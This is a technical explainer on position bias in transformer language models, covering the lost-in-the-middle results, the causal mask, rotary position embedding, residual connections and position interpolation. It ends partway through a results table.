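# Reducing position bias in transformer language models by changing positional encodings and attention masks

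## What is position bias, and which parts of a transformer carry word order?

Position bias is a systematic change in a language model's accuracy or choice that depends on where information appears in the prompt, the text the model receives, rather than on what the information says. Prompts often contain segments, which are units whose order should not matter, such as documents from a search engine, the options of a multiple-choice question, or two candidate responses that the model must compare. Models often perform differently depending on which segment comes first. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists failures in all three settings, including a tendency to prefer the first of two responses.

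Nearly all current language models are transformers, the neural network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Most of a transformer's computations treat every position the same way. It gets word order from two components, the causal mask and the positional encoding. Methods that reduce position bias by altering a model's internal workings either change these components or correct their effects on later computations.

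### Lost in the middle

The best-known form of the bias is named after *Lost in the Middle*, a paper by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. For each question, they built a prompt from that paragraph and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, which were passages that a retrieval system ranked as highly relevant but that lacked the answer. They then moved the answer paragraph through the list while keeping the distractors in the same order. A response counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. Later papers on position bias have often reused this test, which is called multi-document question answering (MDQA).

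With 20 documents in the prompt, the accuracies (in percent) were as follows.

| Place of the answer document | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

The accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, fell 22 points as the answer document moved from first to tenth place, then recovered about 9 points by the end, tracing a U. With no documents, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, which is more than it did when the answer document was in tenth or fifteenth place among 19 distractors. Given the answer document alone, it scored 88.3%. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct show a shallower U, and LongChat-13B barely recovers at the end.

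Liu and colleagues also used a key-value retrieval task to test models with as little language as possible. The prompt holds 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model must match a given key exactly and return its value. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the matching pair was in the middle.

These numbers are out of date. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document design with newer models and found a difference of only 2.1 points between the best and worst positions for GPT-5.2 in English. The U-shaped pattern is not universal either. In the 2023 tests, the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only the end of the prompt. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models often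 did better with information in the middle of long prompts than with information at the start.

### Attention by itself ignores order

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors. Attention is the step in each layer at which one token's vector takes in information from the others. The layer multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$, and then computes

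$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, keeps the scores from growing with $d$. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs this computation in several parallel attention heads, each with its own matrices.

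Nothing in the formulas refers to where a token stands. Suppose three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0 for some query. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the same tokens arrive in another order, each weight travels with its token and the average comes out the same. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this property as

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X),$$

where $X$ stacks the token vectors as rows and $P$ is any reordering of them. Shuffling the input only shuffles the output. A transformer with nothing but this kind of attention would compute the same vector for "dog" in "the dog bit the man" and in "the man bit the dog".

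The remaining components do not add word order. After attention, each layer has a small feed-forward network, which Vaswani and colleagues apply "to each position separately and identically". The matrices that produce queries, keys and values also work on one token at a time, and layer normalisation rescales each vector using only that vector's own entries. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of these operations adds order between segments. The operations do pass on any order that attention has already added to the vectors. A correction can therefore act on hidden states, the vectors between layers, even though these operations did not create the positional signal.

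### The causal mask

A language model writes text one token at a time, so during training a token must not use the tokens after it. The causal mask enforces this by letting each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j > i$, which gives those pairs a weight of zero.

The causal mask alone makes segment order matter. Suppose a prompt contains document A, then document B, then a question. The tokens of B can attend to A, but the tokens of A cannot attend to B. Swapping the documents reverses this. The last token of the question can attend to both documents in either order. If the model has no positional encoding, this token's first-layer output is the same for both orders, because it averages over the same set of values. Its second-layer output differs because the first layer has changed the vectors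 of A and B differently, depending on which document could attend to the other.

The causal mask gives a model enough information to infer roughly where each token is. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal models with no positional encoding and found them competitive with standard ones. They could also recover tokens' absolute positions by probing the models' internal vectors. They conjecture that the model infers a token's position from the number of predecessors that token can attend to.

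The one-way flow can greatly reduce accuracy. In the key-value test, the prompt normally names the wanted key after the list, so no pair in the list can take the key into account. With 300 pairs, the 16K version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the wanted pair was in the worst position. When Liu and colleagues wrote the key both before and after the list, the same model scored 100%. But in multi-document question answering, repeating the question hardly changed how accuracy varied with position, so the bias there cannot arise only because the documents come before the question.

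### Rotary position embedding

The mask fixes which tokens came earlier but doesn't directly measure how far back they are, so transformers usually add positional encodings. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each input vector. Most open models now use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. Li's survey, current to August 2026, lists RoPE for the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Kimi K3, however, has no explicit positional encoding in its attention layers. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 uses.

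RoPE leaves the input vectors and the values alone and acts only on queries and keys. It groups the $d$ entries of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns it about the origin. For the token at position $m$, pair number $k$ turns by the angle $m\theta_k$. (The plain $k$ counts pairs; the bold $\mathbf{k}$ is a key.) If $R(\varphi)$ stands for rotation by $\varphi$, a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ contribute

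$$\big(R(m\theta_k)\,\mathbf{q}\big)^{\top} R(n\theta_k)\,\mathbf{k} \;=\; \mathbf{q}^{\top} R\big((n-m)\theta_k\big)\,\mathbf{k}$$

to the score from that pair of entries, and the full score adds up the contributions of all pairs. The positions survive only in the difference between $m$ and $n$. EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings*, a blog post from an open research group, gives the geometric reason: shifting both tokens by the same amount turns both vectors by the same angle, and a dot product depends only on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them.

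For example, suppose the query and key each have a single pair of entries, equal to $(1, 0)$ before rotation, and $\theta$ is 30 degrees per token.

- With the query at position 5 and the key at position 3, the query turns by 150 degrees to $(-0.87, 0.5)$ and the key by 90 degrees to $(0, 1)$. Their dot product is 0.5.
- With both tokens moved seven places along, to positions 12 and 10, the query turns a full circle back to $(1, 0)$ and the key lands on $(0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product is again 0.5.
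- With the query at 5 and the key moved back to 2, the angle between them grows to 90 degrees and the dot product drops to 0.

The speeds $\theta_k$ come from a single constant, the RoPE base $b$:

$$\theta_k = b^{-2k/d}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1 .$$

The first pair always turns by one radian per token, completing a circle in a little over six tokens. Each later pair turns more slowly, at a rate set by the base. With the original base of 10,000 and heads of 128 entries, the slowest pair needs about 54,000 tokens for one circle. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists a base of 500,000 for Llama 3, and with that base the slowest pair needs about 2.6 million. Llama 2 used a base of 10,000 and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so 46 of its 64 pairs completed at least one circle in training and 18 never did. For those 18, longer texts produce angles that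 are out of distribution, meaning they did not occur in training.

A base that is too small also hurts retrieval. Men and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on texts of 4,096 tokens, using a base of 100. The model could retrieve information only from roughly the last 500 tokens.

### Long-term decay

Su and colleagues presented it as an advantage of RoPE that the dependency between tokens decays as their distance grows. The simplest case is a query and a key that are identical, with length one in every pair. Their score (before the division by $\sqrt{d}$) is then $\sum_k \cos\big((m-n)\theta_k\big)$. With eight entries and a base of 10,000 there are four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, and the sum takes these values:

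| Distance in tokens | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.00 | 1.96 | 3.78 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.13 |

The score declines overall with distance, but it oscillates because the fast-rotating pairs repeatedly come back into alignment. Men and colleagues describe two forms of decay. The upper bound on the attention score falls, and the advantage of keys that resemble the query over random keys shrinks. Under their assumptions, this advantage is proportional to the same sum of cosines. Either form of decay makes it harder to distinguish a relevant passage far back in the prompt from irrelevant text.

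Researchers disagree about how far this describes trained models. The argument for decay assumes that queries and keys already point the same way. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, prove that for any query and any chosen distance there is a key whose attention weight peaks at exactly that distance. In the two-dimensional example, if the key is replaced by $(0, 1)$, a quarter turn ahead of the query, the dot product rises from 0 at distance zero to 1 at a distance of three tokens. They also show that for random Gaussian queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance, so there is no decay on average. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found heads that use the fast pairs to attend to one fixed relative position, such as the previous token. Long-term decay is best read as a tendency that RoPE makes easy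 but that individual heads can learn to avoid. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the causal mask also counteracts this decay over many layers by strengthening the influence of early tokens.

### Measuring the bias

Two numbers summarise a curve like those in the first table. If $a_p$ is the accuracy with the relevant segment in place $p$, and there are $P$ places, then

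$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_p, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_p a_p - \min_p a_p .$$

*Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports both mean accuracy and the gap between the best and worst places for its method of rescaling rotary positions. Li and colleagues also use this gap. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a mean of 61.1% over the five places and a gap of 22.0 points. Claude-1.3 had a much smaller gap, 4.2 points, but a lower mean, 58.0%, so the gap alone does not show which model answered more questions correctly.

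The same trap awaits anyone who compares a method with its baseline. The figures below are invented.

| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 76 | 58 | 54 | 56 | 64 | 61.6 | 22 |
| Method X | 62 | 58 | 54 | 56 | 60 | 58.0 | 8 |
| Method Y | 74 | 66 | 64 | 65 | 68 | 67.4 | 10 |

Method X has the smallest gap, but only because it lowers performance at the first and last positions without improving it at any other. Method Y is plainly the better choice, despite its slightly larger gap. The gap is therefore of little use without the mean, and preferably the whole curve.

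Sampling noise also inflates the gap, because the gap compares the places with the highest and lowest scores. If a model had no position bias and a true accuracy of 60%, a test with a separate set of 500 questions for each of five places would still show a gap of about 5 points on average. Reusing the same questions in every place, as these tests do, reduces the noise, but noise can still account for much of a gap of 2 or 3 points.

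### Reducing the gap and removing the dependence on order

Some methods are designed to make the curve flatter and higher, while the output still depends on the order of the segments. Others are designed to achieve order invariance, which means the output is the same for every order. Wang and colleagues make this distinction when they aim to "eliminate" position bias rather than merely "mitigate" it.

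Order invariance is a much stronger condition than a zero gap. It forces the gap to zero, since moving the answer document is one way of reordering the segments. But a model with no gap may still depend on order, because it could score 60% at every position while answering a different 60% of the questions correctly each time. Testing every order is impractical beyond a few segments, as 20 documents have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. A method therefore has to guarantee invariance by construction, which means that neither the mask nor the positional encoding may depend on the order of the segments. The method must still preserve word order within each segment, or the model could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Invariance does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt is also invariant. It is suitable only when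 the order of the segments carries no meaning, which rules out the chapters of a novel or the turns of a conversation.

Both aims require white-box methods, which read or change a model's internal computation, such as its rotation angles or its mask. They need access to the model's weights and code, so someone who can only send prompts and read replies can reorder the documents but cannot use these methods.

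## Why do models favour the start and the end of a prompt?

The causal mask and the positional encoding favour opposite ends of the prompt. Over many layers, the mask increases the influence of early tokens, while RoPE and similar encodings tend to favour recent ones. The residual connection also favours recent tokens. Some researchers attribute the U-shaped curve to the combination of these effects, while others put more weight on what models have to retrieve during training.

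### How the mask favours early tokens

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) treats the mask as a directed graph. Each token is a node, and an arrow runs from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ can attend to $j$. Information at $j$ can reach $i$ along any route between them that follows one arrow per layer. Under the causal mask, the first token has an arrow to every token, while the last has an arrow only to itself.

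With three tokens and two layers, three routes lead from the first token to the third: 1→1→3, 1→2→3 and 1→3→3. Two routes lead to the third token from the second, and one from the third token itself. The imbalance grows quickly with depth. In a 32-layer model, about 30 trillion routes connect the first token to the twentieth, while only one connects the twentieth to itself.

The routes also carry weights. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may attend to. The attention matrix, with one row for each attending token, is then

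$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After one layer, the third token's vector draws equally on all three tokens. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the vectors at the second and third positions now contain part of the first token. The first token's share of the third vector is therefore $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \approx 61\%$, against 28% for the second token and 11% for the third. After ten such layers, the first token's share is 99.8%.

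Wu and colleagues prove that this happens with uneven attention too. Let $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s content that comes from input token $j$ at depth $t$. For every $j$ after the first,

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\big)^t ,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The shares of all tokens but the first therefore shrink exponentially with depth, whatever the text. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay bounded, so that softmax gives every permitted pair a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. Each layer then moves some influence to the first token, which attends only to itself and so never passes any back.

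Other masks change how quickly this collapse happens or which tokens end up with the influence. A sliding-window mask, which limits each token to a fixed number of predecessors, slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A prefix mask, which lets all tokens attend to the first $K$ tokens, spreads the influence over those $K$.

A positional encoding that favours nearby tokens works against the mask. For an encoding that subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, Wu and colleagues find that influence at depth $t$ peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. With $m = 0.8$, the value used in their experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens back at depth 10 and 26 at depth 32. They derive a similar trade-off for RoPE, whose slowly rotating pairs produce a much gentler decay.

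However, trained language models do not collapse onto their first token, even with dozens of layers. The collapse theorem applies to networks made only of attention, and real transformers also have a path that carries information around attention.

### Residual connections and the end of the prompt

A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector it received, instead of replacing that vector. This residual connection lets a token keep much of its own content from layer to layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include it by writing each layer as a weighted mixture:

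$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P^{(T)} = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)} .$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every token unchanged, $A^{(t)}$ mixes tokens through attention, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of the attention path in layer $t$. The last row of the product $P^{(T)}$ shows how much each input token influences the final token, which the model uses to predict the next token.

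The three-token example shows what each part does. In the last two rows of the table, the encoding halves a token's attention weight for each step of distance.

| Influence on the third token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, attention only ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, with residual connections ($\lambda = \tfrac12$) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Two layers, residual connections and encoding | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
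| Four layers, residual connections and encoding | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Residual connections alone turn the slope of influence across the prompt into a U, with peaks at the start and end. The positional encoding moves influence towards the end, which removes the U in a model with only two layers. With four layers, the attention mask's effect builds up enough to restore it.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that these shifts, which they call drifts, hold in general. They consider the total influence of the first $k$ tokens, for any $k$ short of the whole prompt:

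- Each further layer under the causal mask raises this total or leaves it unchanged.
- Stronger residual connections, meaning smaller values of $\lambda_t$, lower it or leave it unchanged.
- An encoding that adds larger scores for more recent tokens also lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

The proofs assume that, of any two tokens, the later one puts no more of its attention on the first $k$ tokens than the earlier one does. This is nearly true of the averaged attention patterns in the tested models. With RoPE, about 0.42% of the comparisons violated it, by tiny amounts.

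The three drifts do not guarantee a U-shaped pattern. In one counterexample, the last of three tokens puts 98% of its attention on the middle one, and in a continuous version of the model the influences are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14. Residual connections do not always prevent collapse either. With $\lambda$ fixed at one half and even attention, the first token's share reaches 90% after ten layers. Under boundedness assumptions like those of Wu and colleagues, the outcome in an infinitely deep network depends on the sum of the $\lambda_t$. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum is finite, but the first token has all the influence if it is infinite.

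### Tests on trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the predicted curves with measurements from ten trained models (3 to 176 billion parameters) on three text collections. All 30 settings used 256-token inputs. They measured an input token's influence by how much a small change in its input vector changes the probability of the predicted next token. They estimated $\lambda_t$ without these influence measurements, by comparing the lengths of the vectors on the two paths in each layer.

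The researchers compared the predicted and measured curves using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that influence would have to move along the prompt to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The attention-only theory had a mean distance of 0.62 because it placed nearly all the influence on the first token. Fixing $\lambda$ at one half reduced the distance only to 0.60. Using the measured values of $\lambda_t$ reduced it to 0.09, and this version was the closest in all 30 settings. The ranking stayed the same with inputs of 2,048 tokens, and also when the researchers blanked out tokens instead of using gradients.

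The strength of this evidence for a purely architectural cause depends on the encoding. Five of the models use ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty for distance from each attention score. The researchers could set the content part of these models' scores to zero and keep only the mask and the penalties. This is impossible with RoPE, which has nothing to rotate without queries and keys, so they instead averaged each token's actual contribution to the attention output in the trained model. The good fit for RoPE models therefore shows that the theory correctly adds up contributions across layers, but those contributions already reflect training. The values of $\lambda_t$ also reflect training in both groups.

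In a second test, the researchers multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 measured changes were in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For Qwen2.5-7B with attention outputs multiplied by 0.8, the theory predicted that the influence of the last 26 tokens would rise by 5.3 percentage points, but it rose by 2.2.

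The theory leaves out feed-forward networks and normalisation, and it averages over attention heads. It also predicts influence rather than whether a model answers correctly, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to retrieval accuracy for future work. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides part of this link. In its experiments, models gave more attention to the first and last items in a list of documents or examples, and performed better when the important item received more attention.

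### Separating the mask from RoPE

Wang and colleagues measured how accurately Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions using 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, as they moved that document through the list. They then repeated the test with all attention between documents blocked and the RoPE positions unchanged. The causal mask normally lets earlier documents influence the answer through later ones as well as directly. Blocking attention between documents removes this advantage, so the remaining effect of order comes from RoPE.

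The difference between the two accuracy curves estimates what attention between documents contributes. It was mostly larger when the answer document came early, as the theory predicts for the mask. With that attention blocked, accuracy generally rose towards the end of the list, which fits a recency preference from RoPE, although the last position was an exception. Llama-3-70B-Instruct showed the same general pattern with both 10 and 20 documents.

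This is the most direct evidence that the two components favour opposite ends in a model people use. However, the subtraction assumes that their effects add up. It also compares normal operation with operation under a mask that was not used in training, so some of the difference may reflect general damage from the change of mask. That damage would create a slope only if it varied with position.

### Attention sinks and layer-by-layer measurements

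In many heads, the first few tokens receive a very large share of the attention even when they carry little meaning. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks, and *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) links them to the early-position bias that the mask creates. Wu and colleagues offer a structural reason for where sinks appear. In their theorems, influence collapses onto the same tokens that earlier experiments found to be sinks, which are the first token under a sliding-window mask and all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask.

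A sink on the first token does not alone show that a model prefers the first document, because that token is usually a formatting marker or part of an instruction, and it can receive high attention without passing on anything useful. Disrupting the sinks gives better evidence. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models to repeat lists of words, then disrupted entire attention layers that had a strong sink on the first token. Recall fell most for the first word, but it also fell across the rest of the list. When the task required only the last few words, the same disruption made no significant difference. Sinks thus seem to support retrieval from the whole list, so removing them is a poor way to make retrieval more even.

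Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured position bias in each layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text so that the same words occupied every position, and used gradients to estimate how much each position contributed to the next-word prediction in each layer. The last two positions accounted for about 30 to 40% of the total in early layers, and in the final layer nearly all of it came from the immediately preceding token. The share of the first two positions peaked early and then settled at a lower level. Scrambling the words barely changed how the contributions were distributed across positions, with correlations above 0.99, so this distribution does not depend on the meaning of the text.

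This need not contradict the theory, in which depth strengthens the start, because the two measure different things. The theory traces influence back to the input tokens, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measure the importance of each position's hidden state partway through the network. By a late layer, information from the first word may already have moved into the last token's vector, where it counts towards the last position. The model also computes its prediction from that vector, so the final layer has to favour it. The windows were also short, though the middle positions were more clearly suppressed with 50 words.

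### Architecture or training?

If the U-shape comes from the architecture, an untrained network should already have it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) tested this on a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and inputs of 2,048 tokens. The final token's vector responded most to changes at the two ends of the input. Removing RoPE barely changed the curve (rank correlation 0.99), because RoPE causes no decay on average when queries and keys are random. The trained model also had the U-shape, but the ratio between its highest and lowest points was about 1,000, compared with about 100 before training.

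The two arms of this curve differ, however. At the start, influence falls gradually over many tokens. At the end, the untrained network has a spike on the final token alone, and the residual connections carry only that token's content straight to the output. In a typical question-answering prompt, that token belongs to the question or to the cue for the answer, so the spike cannot explain why models make good use of the last document. The rise spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens only in the trained model. Herasimchyk and colleagues similarly object that Chowdhury's formula gives a declining curve with a spike at the end, not the broad U of trained models. Chowdhury in turn calls their account partly circular because it relies on values of $\lambda_t$ from trained networks.

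Salvatore and colleagues examined the role of the training task by training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In one task, free recall, the models had to recall the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the other, they had to recall only the last one to seven words.

Models trained on free recall remembered nearly every word but tended to start with the first. Those trained on the second task did best on the most recent words. Training on both tasks gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama-3.2 1B still recalled almost the full list but now started from either end. The researchers conclude that the U-shape is an adaptation to training text that sometimes requires information from anywhere in the context and sometimes mostly requires recent information.

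The architecture also played a role in their results. After free-recall training, a recurrent network, which reads a list strictly in order, also favoured the start, but T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other, did not. Training that placed equal demands on all positions therefore produced a preference for the start only in models that process text in one direction.

Wu and colleagues varied both the data and the architecture in experiments with small attention-only networks that had to match a query to one of eight items. When the relevant item was equally likely to be in any position, the networks still favoured the start, and deeper networks did so more strongly, but none showed a U-shaped bias towards both the start and the end. When the relevant item was always first or last, networks with RoPE or the original sine encoding developed the U-shaped bias, while a network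 with only the causal mask learned to favour only the start.

Training can also weaken the bias without changing the architecture. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long texts. At first, the model gave the correct answer a much lower probability when the relevant passage was 30 to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness shrank substantially with further training.

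The evidence links the preference for the start mainly to the causal mask, since this preference appears in proofs, in untrained networks and in small networks trained on balanced data. The preference for the last documents depends more on the encoding and on training. A decisive test would train full-size models on two collections of text that differ only in where the useful information lies, once with a causal mask and once with a bidirectional one, and measure answer accuracy as well as influence. The causal models should show the same curve after either collection if the architecture dominates, while under both masks the curve should change with the location of the useful information if training dominates.

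### What the account predicts for each intervention

Weakening the encoding's preference for recent tokens should move influence towards the start, but it may not help the middle much. In the three-token example, removing the encoding from the two-layer network raises the first token's share from 0.15 to 0.32, but the middle token's only from 0.23 to 0.24. A method that makes distant tokens look nearer could therefore improve the use of early documents most, and could widen the gap in a model that already favours the start. The proof covers encodings that add a fixed bias to the attention scores. The prediction is less certain for RoPE, because individual heads can learn to attend to tokens at a particular distance.

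Making attention weaker or stronger relative to the residual connections should only shift the bias between the start and the end of the prompt. Weaker attention favours the end and stronger attention favours the start, as the experiment with factors of 0.8 and 1.2 showed.

Blocking attention between documents should remove most of the advantage the mask gives early documents and leave the encoding's bias toward late ones, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues observed. Blocking this attention also prevents the model from combining documents before it reaches the question. The account gives little guidance on corrections to hidden states, such as rescaling channels that carry a positional signal, because it describes how much influence flows between positions and not which channels carry it.

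A network with a causal mask favours early tokens even without positional encoding, so changing the encoding alone cannot remove the mask's effect. Wang and colleagues therefore change both the encoding and the mask in their order-invariant method.

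## What does compressing rotary positions change, and why treat attention heads differently?

Dividing every token's position by a number slightly above 1 before applying RoPE makes distant tokens look nearer. This weakens whatever preference RoPE gives to recent text, and it requires no training. It also makes short distances harder to distinguish, which affects some attention heads more than others. Zhang and colleagues' *Found in the Middle* therefore proposes Multi-scale Positional Encoding (Ms-PoE), which divides positions by a different number in each head.

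### Position interpolation

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, introduced the rescaling for another purpose. Meta had trained its LLaMA models on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and their predictions collapsed on longer ones. Chen and colleagues compressed the longer input into the familiar range by replacing each position $m$ with

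$$m' = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{L'}{L},$$

where $L$ is the length used in training and $L'$ is the new length. Going from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens takes a scaling factor of $r = 4$, and the token at position 8,000 then gets the rotation that belonged to position 2,000.

RoPE scores depend only on differences between positions, so the division shrinks every distance by the same factor. At $r = 1.5$, the model treats a token 3,000 places back as if it were 2,000 places back, and the previous token as if it were two thirds of a place back. Li describes the same change as keeping the positions and turning every pair of entries more slowly, at $\theta_k / r$ instead of $\theta_k$. At $r = 1.5$, the fastest pair turns 38 degrees per token instead of 57.

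When the aim is to reduce position bias, the prompt already fits within the range of positions the model was trained on, so compression only makes the model treat the prompt as shorter than it is.

### The cost of fractional positions

In training, the distance between two tokens is always a whole number. At $r = 1.5$, two out of three distances are fractions, which are out of distribution. Chen and colleagues explain why this need not be disastrous. For a given query and key, the score is a sum of smooth waves in the distance, so it cannot bend sharply between two neighbouring whole numbers. Let $a(s)$ be the score at distance $s$ (before the division by $\sqrt{d}$), and let $a_{\text{line}}(s)$ be the value on the straight line between the scores at the nearest whole numbers. They prove that

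$$|a(s) - a_{\text{line}}(s)| \;\le\; \frac{d}{32 \ln b}\,\max_k |h_k| ,$$

where $b$ is the RoPE base and $|h_k|$ is the largest amount that pair $k$ can contribute to the score. With heads of 128 entries and a base of 10,000, the right-hand side is 0.43 times the largest $|h_k|$, which is small next to a sum over 64 pairs. Chen and colleagues note that this is about 600 times smaller than the known bound for distances beyond the trained range, although the comparison is between two upper limits and not between actual errors.

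The bound keeps individual scores from becoming extreme, but a head's attention can still shift to a different token. Some heads use the fast pairs to attend to the previous token, as Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B. The score in such a head peaks at distance 1 before the division and at distance $r$ after it. The table shows the effect on a head that uses only the fastest pair, with its score scaled to a maximum of 1.

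| Scaling factor | Score of the previous token | Score of the token two places back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At 1.5 the head scores the two tokens equally, and above 1.5 it scores the wrong one higher. The same tie occurs with any number of pairs if they all peak at distance 1.

Chen and colleagues measured the damage using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a collection of books, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 7.20 on inputs of 2,048 tokens. With interpolated positions and no further training, its perplexity rose to 16.1 on inputs of 8,192 tokens ($r = 4$) and 112 at 16,384 tokens ($r = 8$). A thousand steps of fine-tuning brought both perplexities below 7.

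Fine-tuning did not fully restore accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the same model scored 76.1% before the extension and 73.2%, 69.8% and 64.7% after extensions by factors of 4, 8 and 16. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell by less than 2 points even at the largest factor. Chen and colleagues suggest that accuracy on BoolQ falls because the test requires close attention to word order within a short paragraph, which is consistent with the loss of local precision. The drop at a factor of 4 may come more from the fine-tuning text, since using another text collection reduced it to 0.6 points. Methods for reducing position bias use much smaller factors, but they also skip the fine-tuning.

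Later methods for long inputs are meant to protect short distances. *YaRN* (2023) argues that position interpolation removes the fast components because it stretches all pairs equally. One alternative is to raise the RoPE base. In the version Li describes, for heads of 128 entries, raising the base from 10,000 to about 15,100 slows the slowest pair by a factor of 1.5 and leaves the fastest pair unchanged. Ms-PoE keeps the plain division and protects short distances by choosing which heads to compress most.

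### One factor for every head

Zhang and colleagues first tested a single compression factor for all heads, without fine-tuning. They tested two 2023 chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, on 500 questions with ten documents each. The table gives Vicuna-7B's accuracy (in percent) when the answer is in the first, fifth or tenth document. The mean and the gap are based on only these three accuracies.

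| Scaling factor | 1st | 5th | 10th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 17.0 |
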